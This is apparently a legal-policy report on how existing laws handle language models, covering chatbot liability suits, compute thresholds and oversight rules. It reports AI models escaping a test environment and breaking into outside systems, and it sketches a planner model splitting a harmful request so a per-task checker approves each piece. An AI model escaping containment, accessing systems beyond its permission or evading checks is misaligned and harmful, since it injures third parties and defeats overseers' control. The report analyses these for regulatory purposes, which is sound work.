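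The conversation predates ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably not a modern language model. The reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, because the airline's duty came from its relationship with a customer. Nobody had to work out which company in a chain had caused the error.

A language model could make carelessness harder to prove. Air Canada could have corrected a scripted answer by editing one sentence. A language model can still give occasional wrong answers after a company has tested it on thousands of questions, and the company may argue that this testing was reasonable care. It may also argue that a customer who has read "this assistant can make mistakes" shouldn't rely on the answer. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, which could still accept either argument.

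### The suits over chatbot harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company designed the app to seem human and released it without adequate protection for children. Her claims included negligence, deceptive practices and product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defect even if it was careful.

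To prove product liability, she had to show that the app was a product, that its design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused her son's death. Software fits the first condition awkwardly because American courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the harm came from its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where it came from ideas the characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

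The distinction between design and expression works for age checks but is harder to apply to a model that encourages a despairing teenager, because the developer shaped that behaviour through training, while the harm came through words. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide the question in this case.

Causation is likely to be the main dispute in similar cases. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. The company answered that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury would have to decide whether a safer design would have prevented his death, and the evidence in a suicide case will rarely give a clear answer.

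State attorneys general can avoid part of this problem. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states did the same on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on common policies.

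State consumer protection laws generally prohibit deceptive and unfair business practices. To prove deception, a state usually has to show that a practice was likely to mislead consumers, not that it caused a particular death. These laws also cover conversations that involve no sale or vote, which California's bot law does not. But a deception claim depends on what the company said, so a developer that promises less about safety is harder to sue on that basis. An unfairness claim avoids this problem, though the state must show that the practice itself did harm.

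### Europe rewrites its product liability directive

The EU eventually legislated on whether software is a product rather than leaving the question to its courts. Its 1985 directive made producers liable without fault for defective products, which it defined as movable goods and electricity. Lawyers disagreed for decades about whether that definition included software. The injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. In 2021 the CJEU held that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader had injured her foot.

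Directive 2024/2853 expressly makes software a product, and its recitals mention AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. To make proof easier, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A maker also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates, which suits language models better than a rule that considers only the product's condition on the day of sale.

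The horseradish problem remains because, under the new recitals, information is not a product. A developer whose chatbot gives the same advice could therefore argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. The better reading is probably that a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is defective software, but courts have not yet decided.

The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and loss of property or private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not count on their own, so neither the rejected job applicant nor Moffatt could use it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

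### What a claimant still has to prove

| Law | New text needed? | Main difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| US employment discrimination | No | Showing that the model scored the applicants and caused a disparity |
| US credit refusal notices | No | Finding out whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Misrepresentation | No | Showing carelessness when occasional errors are unavoidable |
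| US consumer protection | No | Showing that the company's claims were misleading or its conduct unfair |
| US product liability | Not so far, if other courts treat chatbots as products | Separating design from words, and proving cause |
| EU product liability | Yes, in 2024 | Separating defective software from wrong information |

Five of the six laws have therefore applied to automated systems without being amended, although for employment and product liability this rests on early rulings by individual trial judges. Lawmakers had to replace the bank validation rules and the draft AI Act much sooner. The older laws didn't need replacing because a claimant doesn't have to show what a system was for or what kind of model it contained.

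The weakness of these laws is that somebody has to know about the harm and sue. More than 80 per cent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited by Claims Journal, yet there has been little litigation. Experts quoted there suggest that many applicants don't know about the software and that such cases are complicated. An applicant whose CV a recruiter pasted into a chatbot has nothing comparable to the chatbot answer that Moffatt had read and could show to the tribunal.

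The courts are also slow. Mobley sued in 2023 over job applications dating back to 2017, and in 2027 the parties will still be arguing about who may join his suit. By then employers will have replaced many of these tools several times. A late judgment can still compensate people, but it can't establish whether an employer's current model discriminates.

The usual argument for checking products before release is that compensation works well for an overpriced air fare but badly for a death. Supporters of liability answer that companies change their products to avoid being sued, and there is some evidence for this. In November 2025, with several families' suits pending, Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations with its characters. However, regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause, and the change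 came 21 months after Setzer's death.

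## Which assumptions failed and which other explanations fit

American discrimination law and several other old laws kept working without amendment, and none of them requires a system to have a declared purpose. This suggests that the rules that broke failed because of their assumptions about software. But some of those rules also had a narrow scope or little enforcement, and American regulators were loosening rules for unrelated reasons. The table compares all nine rules or groups of rules, with separate rows where parts of a group had different outcomes.

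| Rule | Assumptions | Outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Identifiable decision, single deployer | Stretched for rankings; bypassed by summaries and private advice | 2023, EU court ruling; 2025, new British text |
| GDPR purpose limitation | Fixed purpose | Stretched | 2024, opinion of the EU data protection authorities |
| GDPR accuracy | A stored record that someone can correct | Bypassed in effect by generated statements | None |
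| GDPR controller duties | Single deployer | Stretched | 2024, the same opinion |
| Canada's directive | Fixed purpose, single deployer | Held for planned projects; bypassed by staff using general assistants | 2023, non-binding guide |
| Model cards | Fixed purpose | Stretched | Longer system cards, introduced gradually |
| US medical device rules | Fixed purpose, no unreviewed changes | Held for declared medical products; bypassed by general chatbots | 2026, lighter enforcement for some doctors' software |
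| SR 11-7 | Fixed purpose, single deployer, numerical output | Bypassed, then carved out | 2026, replacement guidance |
| California's bot law | An owner who intends what the bot says | Held for deceptive sales and election bots; otherwise bypassed | 2025, separate law on companion chatbots |
| Illinois's video interview act | Single deployer, recorded interviews | Held for recordings; otherwise bypassed | 2024, separate law on AI in employment |
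| OECD definition of AI | Objectives that humans define | Amended | 2023, new wording |
| EU AI Act, first draft | Fixed purpose, single deployer | Amended | 2024, added chapter on general-purpose models |
| US discrimination, credit, consumer and product liability law; Canadian misrepresentation law | None of the three | Held, partly on early rulings | None needed |
| EU product liability | A product is a physical thing | Amended | 2024, new directive |

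Some of these entries are open to dispute. The ruling that Workday can be an employer's agent relies on a broad reading of the law's old word "agent", so one could say the law was stretched. Sharma and Molamohammadi also think American employment law does assume that an employer controls the whole hiring process. If they are right, the law survived despite assuming a single deployer, because Congress had also written "any agent" into it.

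### Counting by assumption

Six rules in the table relied on the fixed-purpose assumption, and none of them held throughout. Four were carved out, bypassed or amended, at least in part. Authorities and developers stretched the other two, purpose limitation and model cards. The single-deployer assumption also appears in six rows, and five of those rules were carved out, bypassed or amended. Only Article 22 depended fully on an identifiable decision by a system, and one case is too few to estimate how often rules with that assumption fail.

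We can't tell from the counts which assumption caused more of the failures. Canada's directive, SR 11-7 and the draft AI Act all failed, and each relied on both a fixed purpose and a single deployer. Among the remaining rules, one of the three that relied on a fixed purpose failed, as did two of the three that relied on a single deployer.

Four of the five rules in the table that made none of the three assumptions were also bypassed or amended. Two of these changes are weak evidence about language models, since the OECD's new wording mainly removed doubt and lawyers had argued for decades about whether software was a product. But the GDPR's accuracy duty and California's bot law failed to cover much of what language models do, so the list of three assumptions is incomplete.

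Comparing cases under the same rule gives better evidence than the counts. An app that tells patients what is causing their cough is a medical device, but the FDA leaves alone a general chatbot that gives the same answer using the same model. The statute and agency are the same, so the difference comes mostly from the declared purpose. Under the draft AI Act, a company that had trained its own CV-screening model could have met the duty to document the training data, but a company that rented a model could not have.

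The most useful comparison for the assumption of an identifiable decision is between Article 22 and Canada's directive. Both can cover a model that ranks people, but only the directive clearly covers one that summarises a file, because it applies to any system that assists an official. American credit law also depends on a decision, the refusal of a loan, and applies whether a person or a machine made it. A rule can therefore safely depend on a decision if nobody has to prove that the system made it.

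### What else the rules assumed

SR 11-7 assumed that models produce numbers. Credit memos written by language models were hard to validate, but more because they are prose than because a language model wrote them. The medical device rules and Canada's directive both assumed that software changes only when the organisation that has to comply decides to change it. That assumption fails for a rented language model, which its provider can change.

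Model cards, the Illinois duty to explain and the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit all assume that someone can describe the system. The developer of a language model can describe its training data, but not what the model will do with one employer's applicants. Credit law fared well but has the same weakness, since a bank that lets a language model decide may be unable to give the real reasons for a refusal.

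Most of these assumptions, including the one that software has a fixed purpose, probably have a common origin. In the systems that rule-makers knew, a programmer or statistician had settled in advance what the software would do. That person could state its purpose, explain its factors, correct its records and answer for its false statements. If so, the half-dozen causes of failure in the table mostly reflect one change in how people make software, which affected different rules in different ways.

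### Were the rules already weak?

Narrow scope explains much of what happened to California's bot law. Legislators limited it to sales and votes, partly to protect free speech, so a bot that deceived people for companionship or amusement was already outside the law in 2019. The draft AI Act is the clearest counterexample to this explanation, because it covered AI in almost every sector and lawmakers still had to add a chapter for general-purpose models.

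Weak compliance is another possible explanation, because it began before ChatGPT. In October 2022 more than half the models on Hugging Face had no model card, and Canadian departments published few assessments from the start. Better enforcement would have produced more model cards and assessments. But developers still wouldn't have known what to write under "intended use", and a department still wouldn't have known that an officer had pasted a benefit file into a chatbot. Weak compliance also can't explain why the draft AI Act needed repair, because nobody yet had a duty to comply with it. SR 11-7 is another counterexample. Examiners visit banks regularly, but most of the banks that Risk.net surveyed still didn't validate language models by default.

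Deregulation accounts for part of the change in bank guidance. The OCC bulletin that announced the 2026 text also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering. The agencies were partly tidying up old documents, but they also loosened the rules for conventional models, and language models can't be the reason for that.

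The motives for the European Commission's GDPR proposals were mixed too. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the April draft, kept Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. It also proposed a recital under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That recital addresses an old complaint from lenders and has little to do with chatbots. The Commission's change to purpose limitation is more relevant to language models. According to EDRi (2026), it would let companies reuse data for research without the usual compatibility assessment, and its wide definition of research could include commercial AI development.

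Deregulation can't explain the AI Act's new chapter, which gave developers duties that weren't in the first draft. It also doesn't fit the banks' decision to call Copilot a productivity tool, because they could do that without any change to the guidance.

Vagueness may explain why some of the rules survived, but not all of them. Purpose limitation still applies to training because the authorities accept a description of the model's type and functions where the law requires a specified purpose. A ban on "unfair" practices can likewise cover almost any practice a court objects to. But the credit rule, which requires a lender to give the principal reasons it actually used, is specific and needed no new text. The accuracy duty failed even though its wording is vague and doesn't mention databases or any other technology, because nobody can yet reliably correct what a model will say about a person.

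None of these explanations covers all the cases. They work best for the bot law, Canada's missing assessments and the looser rules for conventional bank models. The failed assumptions better explain why the draft AI Act needed a new chapter, why the device rules treat identical answers differently and why no one can carry out the accuracy duty.

### How much nine cases can show

The nine cases are well-known rules that language models put under visible pressure, not a random sample. Rules that kept working would have been less likely to attract attention, so the failure rates are probably higher here than for older rules in general.

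The result also depends on how one groups the laws. Counting each of the five laws in the row that held as a separate rule gives eighteen rules, nine of which relied on at least one of the three assumptions. None of those nine held throughout, but five of the other nine did. If the five successes were distributed by chance, all of them would fall among the rules that relied on none of the assumptions about 1.5 per cent of the time. If the five laws count as one rule, as in the table, the equivalent probability is 36 per cent.

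Even the smaller figure would overstate the evidence because the rules are not independent. Four rows come from the GDPR, and the AI Act took its method from EU product law and much of its definition of an AI system from the OECD. Anyone who lists a rule's assumptions today also knows how the rule fared, and will find a failed assumption more easily in a rule that failed. In a fairer test, lawyers would code the assumptions in a larger set of rules from the original texts, without being told what happened later.

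Because the steps are visible in the texts and in what companies did, the cases can therefore support claims about how particular rules failed, but not about how often a rule with a given assumption will fail.

### Should laws avoid naming technologies?

The laws that kept working forbid an outcome or govern a relationship, which seems to support a long-standing argument for technology-neutral law. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) describes such law as regulating behaviour rather than technology. The US Copyright Act of 1976, for example, protects works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed". Supporters expect technology-neutral laws to need fewer updates and to treat old and new technologies equally.

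In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to generative AI. Dickinson argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, and that the largest companies have the most influence over rules written for it. One example is Mississippi's age-verification law for social media, after which the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson thinks general rules on harm, contracts and crime already cover most of what matters, because "fraud is still fraud". Courts can adapt those rules case by case, so Dickinson wants new legislation to be rare, modest and general.

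The draft AI Act needed major changes within three years, which supports the point about prediction. But Dickinson's preferred alternative relies on people bringing cases, and most rejected applicants don't know that software ranked them. The EU also had to pass a new directive to settle whether software is a product, so general law doesn't always adapt by itself.

Laws with neutral wording can also contain assumptions about technology. The GDPR names no technique, and in April 2026 EU governments objected that an article on AI training would contradict its neutral character. But the regulation still assumes a purpose, a record and a decision, and language models caused problems with all three. The older laws benefited because claimants could rely on them without first fitting the system into categories like these.

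The governments reversed their position in October and approved a clause on AI training. noyb objects that the clause covers data use "in the context of AI", which could include any project with some AI component. When a rule grants a privilege to a named technology, companies have a reason to claim the label, just as banks avoided the label "model" when it brought a duty.

The best-known criticism of neutrality comes from copyright law. In Linford's summary, Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, identifies four problems:

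1. A legislature can't know what it will cost to apply an old rule to a technology it has never seen.
2. Broad wording leaves a wide zone of doubt, and people litigate there for years because the legislature believes its law needs no update.
3. Results depend on what a judge looks at. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts held them liable on different grounds, partly because their designs differed.
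4. Neutrality can hide a choice in favour of established businesses, whose models the old rule already suits.

All but the last of these have close parallels here. A strict reading of the GDPR's accuracy duty might make chatbots unlawful, though nobody decided in 2016 that it should. After SCHUFA, companies have to guess how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. The judge in the Character.AI case separated the app's design from its characters' words, much as the copyright judges had to choose between a system's structure and its output.

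Greenberg would give copyright owners rights over listed categories of technology. An agency would decide whether a new technology belongs to one of them, and most technologies outside the list would be subject to a fee set by the agency. Linford accepts much of the criticism but rejects this remedy, because each category would have its own unclear boundary, producing "a plethora of penumbrae". Linford also denies that neutrality is a pretence, since Congress deliberately chose to cover future technologies. The table partly supports Linford's worry about categories. Banks and regulators disagreed about what a model is, and California's definition of a bot doesn't make clear whether it covers an agent that uses its owner's account.

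In *Focusing Privacy Law*, Ohm (2025) objects to the breadth of privacy law rather than its neutrality. A single privacy law for the whole economy leaves the details to agencies, and American agencies lack the money and increasingly the legal power to settle them. Ohm would prefer many narrow laws, each covering a particular use or a sensitive kind of information, such as health data. Narrow laws might also attract less lobbying. Ohm does not want to return to laws for single industries, because information no longer stays within one industry.

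The two Illinois laws show that narrow rules last better when their scope depends on outcomes rather than methods. The video interview act and the 2024 employment law both concern hiring, so both are narrow in Ohm's sense. The 2024 law names AI, so it isn't neutral, but its scope depends mainly on what happens to the applicant, while the video act's scope depends on how the employer holds the interview.

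## What the failures predict for rules written today

Lawmakers who have written AI rules since ChatGPT mostly had general-purpose models in mind, so their rules depend less on a system's declared purpose. But these lawmakers made other assumptions about how companies build and use AI, and five already look doubtful: that training compute shows how capable a model is, that regulators can judge models one at a time, that danger begins with release, that an organisation knows when AI has influenced a decision, and that people can check a system's actions in time.

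### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a legal rule applies to a model. The EU AI Act imposes extra safety and security duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as the compliance company Secure Privacy explains. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold as California. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state rewrote the act in March 2026 and adopted California's definition nearly word for word.

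A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate training compute before training finishes, whereas people can argue for years about what a model can do. The drafters assumed that a model's ability rises with training compute and depends on little else.

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The table shows what could happen next under California's definition.

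| Next step | Operations that count | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further, with 2 × 10^25 operations | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| The developer adds another 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Instead, a second company adds 4 × 10^25 to the original model | 1.12 × 10^26 in total, but less for each company | Unclear |
| The original model gets 100 times as long to reason about each question | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
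| A small new model learns from a frontier model's answers | 6 × 10^24 | No |

California's drafters anticipated the first two steps, since SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run. The third step is harder because the law places its duties on a "frontier developer", defined by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Neither company used 10^26 operations, so a frontier model could exist without a frontier developer. The EU deals with this better because a company that modifies a model can become its provider, a question that CMS's *General-purpose AI models* examines. The European Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the original training compute.

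Neither law counts the computing power a model uses while answering. The EU's Code of Practice treats a large increase in that computing power as a reason to reassess a model, but only if the model is already covered.

The last row covers distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Training a small model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^24 operations. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, but the March amendments removed that clause. The AI Act's recitals count the operations used to generate training text. If the larger model has a trillion parameters, generating 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts the small model above the European threshold but well below the American one. But the small model's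 developer may be unable to calculate this, because the leading companies rarely disclose the size of their models.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published figures for its V3 model that imply about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. The EU can respond to such cases because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California has no such power, though its legislature stated in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed".

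A threshold has failed when a model below it does as well as a covered model on tests of helping someone make weapons or break into computers. This is true even though the threshold still picks out the most capable models, because the existence of a better model doesn't reduce the danger from a weaker one that can help someone make a weapon.

### Products built from several models

SB 53 requires large developers to assess their own frontier models. It doesn't count harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed to it. The AI Act likewise places the duties for a model on its provider. Both laws are based on the assumption that testing each model separately reveals most of the danger.

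Suppose a company sells a service that maintains other firms' software. One developer's model plans the work, a second developer's model writes the code, and a small third model approves it. A customer asks for something harmful, and the planner divides it into ten harmless-looking tasks. The second model completes each one, and the third, which receives one task at a time, approves them all. Each model might pass its own developer's tests. The company that combined them hasn't trained any models, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

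The evidence on this is thinner than the evidence on compute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that when AI systems call other systems, no single check captures the combined risk. The argument is based on legal texts and companies' descriptions of their systems, not on a measured failure. It also concerns systems inside one company, which can see all the parts. When three developers are involved, possibly nobody can see all of them, as in the earlier example of the résumé parser and the ranking algorithm.

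Under the AI Act, the company that combines the models would be responsible for a hiring product but would have few duties for a general assistant. An early sign of trouble would be a harmful incident that no developer reports because each considers it another's responsibility.

### Release as the trigger

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, a requirement based on the assumption that the public needs little information before then.

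Developers use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Even a lead this short can matter because, as Kwon and Casper point out, internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access, for example to the company's code or to the computers that train its next model.

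In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three companies. A rule that applies only after release would not have covered the internal-only model, so the assumption that regulation can wait until release has already failed.

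California's legislators partly foresaw the problem. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of internal use and normally send the state a confidential summary of their assessments every three months. They must also review these risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper object that the state gets summaries without the underlying test results and has no means of checking the summaries.

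The duty to report incidents is even narrower. It covers only events that involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It would often not cover a model that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier models. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), finds that the Illinois act lists development as a trigger but still ties its main disclosure duties to deployment.

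### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers in August. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

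The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally doesn't apply to a model used only internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights.

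Pistillo sets out the opposite case. Under recital 97, if a developer builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's "own use". On this reading, a coding assistant that a developer's engineers use every day is covered even if no customer ever sees it. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines also list some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market.

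This argument is persuasive for models at work, but the break-ins happened during tests, which the exemption fits best. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. That may well be right for a model the developer later sells, but it doesn't settle whether the duties apply to one that never leaves the laboratory. Herbosch (2026) therefore concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar incidents may escape the duty.

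The exemption serves a purpose, because researchers need to test dangerous abilities and might test less under full market duties. But its drafters evidently assumed that a test stays inside the laboratory. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when something enters the market. The Act's new chapter no longer assumes a fixed purpose, but it is still built around market entry.

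### Laws on consequential decisions

An AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 covered any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one, such as a decision about a job, a loan or a home. Output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. That definition would cover the recruiter's ranking without the difficulties of GDPR Article 22.

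The legislature postponed the law, then amended it. The amended duties, including the bank disclosures described earlier, begin on 1 January 2027. Nobody has had to comply with them yet, so the evidence has to come from similar rules.

Those rules suggest that scope won't be the main problem. A Colorado employer that doesn't know its recruiters use chatbots will have the same difficulty as Canadian departments, and neither the employer nor the applicant will know that a notice was due. A law about decisions will also miss advice that people act on themselves, as Article 22 does.

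If surveys in 2028 show that most Colorado recruiters use chatbots to read applications but few applicants have ever received a notice, the law is not reaching the conduct it was written for.

### Human oversight when agents are fast

From December 2027, the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Under SB 53, a cyberattack by a model counts towards catastrophic risk if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight". Unless the model had also evaded control, a developer could point to a nominal supervisor and argue that the attack doesn't qualify. Both laws assume that a person will have time to notice a mistake and be willing to act on it.

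Suppose a team of agents takes 2,000 actions an hour, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, or 6 per cent. In an eight-hour day the agents take 16 harmful actions, and the reviewer sees about one of them. Checking every action would take 17 reviewers working at once. They would find a problem in only one case out of a thousand, so they would probably stop looking closely. In the experiments described under Article 22, reviewers missed many errors even when they had only a few cases to judge.

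Speed is only part of the problem, because people can have information in time and still not use it. According to Huxiu, safety experts who investigated the Hugging Face incident found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue.

Oversight can still work if it covers fewer actions. If only 2 per cent of the agents' actions, or 40 an hour, are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions, the software can hold those for approval, and one reviewer can spend a minute and a half on each. This relies on limiting what the agents are permitted to do, as the OCC's framework for banks also suggests. A company can check its logs to see whether reviewers are approving nearly everything within seconds, which would mean its oversight has failed.

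### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
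| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

The MONITOR Act's licence depends on release, so the Act would repeat an assumption the summer's incidents have already discredited. The SAFE AI Act would drop that assumption. The wording of such bills matters a lot. Kwon and Casper point out that a 2025 Senate bill covered all developers of advanced models but banned non-compliant deployment only for models that left the developer's custody.

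The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule whether or not the models were on sale. In the example with three developers, someone would still have to work out whose model caused the harm. The draft also lets the regulator require a specified level of human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow. These powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, but the regulator would first have to define "meaningful" oversight, which European authorities have not fully done for Article 22.

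Any law on frontier models also needs a way to identify them. The original FRONTIER Act focused on advanced models and imposed duties that increased with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Because all three proposals are about dangerous models, a rejected job applicant would still depend on laws like Colorado's.

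Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the rate Anthropic has been releasing models, the regulator would begin work on models several generations newer than those Congress had debated.

### Designs meant to last

The older laws that survived mostly prohibit an outcome, which suggests that new rules should tie duties to effects. This works badly for the dangers that frontier laws address, because a court can only act after the harm, and no developer could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. It is still the most durable design for harms that happen often and one at a time, such as biased hiring, provided that people can find out what happened to them.

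A legislature can instead let an agency adjust the trigger. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, and New York's financial regulator, which will run the RAISE Act, has broad power to make rules. An earlier California bill would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the bill fixed a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a model's training cost could fall below that figure whatever compute threshold the state body set.

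An agency that can tighten a rule can also loosen it without a legislative vote, as American bank regulators did when they replaced SR 11-7. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting a minimum that the agency may not go below. Companies also complain that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act's constant experimentation makes it less stable.

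Fixed review dates take less work but are weaker. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's technology department is to advise legislators, starting in 2027, on redefining the scope of SB 53. Legislators can ignore the advice. Canada's regular reviews have also put off fixing the main weaknesses in its directive. An expiry date forces a decision, but if the legislature can't agree, people lose the protection. Expiry is safer for a clause that removes protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill with such a clause, under which states would have regained their powers after three years.

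The last option is to regulate the company instead of the model. A duty to manage risk across everything a developer trains, tests and uses would cover internal models, and no one would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do this in part, because their strictest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A rule that applies only to large developers can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Measuring size by revenue widens this gap, because it also exempts well-funded companies with few sales. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model above 10^26 operations and use it only for its own research. With no sales, it would not count as a large developer and would escape the duties on internal use. The revenue test therefore brings back the assumption that risk comes from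 products on the market. Spending on computing power would be a better measure of size, and New York used that measure until it adopted California's revenue test in March.

The rules for frontier models that look most likely to last place duties on the whole company, use a spending test to decide which companies are covered, and let an agency add smaller developers. These rules would do little for people affected by everyday decisions, who need laws based on a system's effects and some way to learn that AI was involved.

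### Forecasts

The percentages below are judgements, not the output of a model.

| Forecast | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations matches the best models of January 2026 on tests of dangerous abilities | 90% | Distillation and further training make smaller models more capable, and American law counts only part of that work |
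| By the end of March 2027, the Commission opens a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic | 80% | Bloomberg's sources expect it by January, but the Commission has not decided |
| By the end of 2027, the Commission fines either company over the 2026 break-ins | 10% | The research exemption is a strong defence for tests, and such cases are slow |
| By the end of 2028, the EU, California or New York changes its compute threshold or adds another test of ability | 65% | All three can revise their rules, but developers will resist and reviews often slip |
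| By the end of 2028, surveys show far more use of AI in Colorado hiring than notices to applicants | 75% | Employers don't see much of their staff's use of chatbots |
| By the end of 2027, Congress passes one of the three federal bills or a close successor | 25% | Political interest is high, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and sponsors must reintroduce all three in the new Congress |
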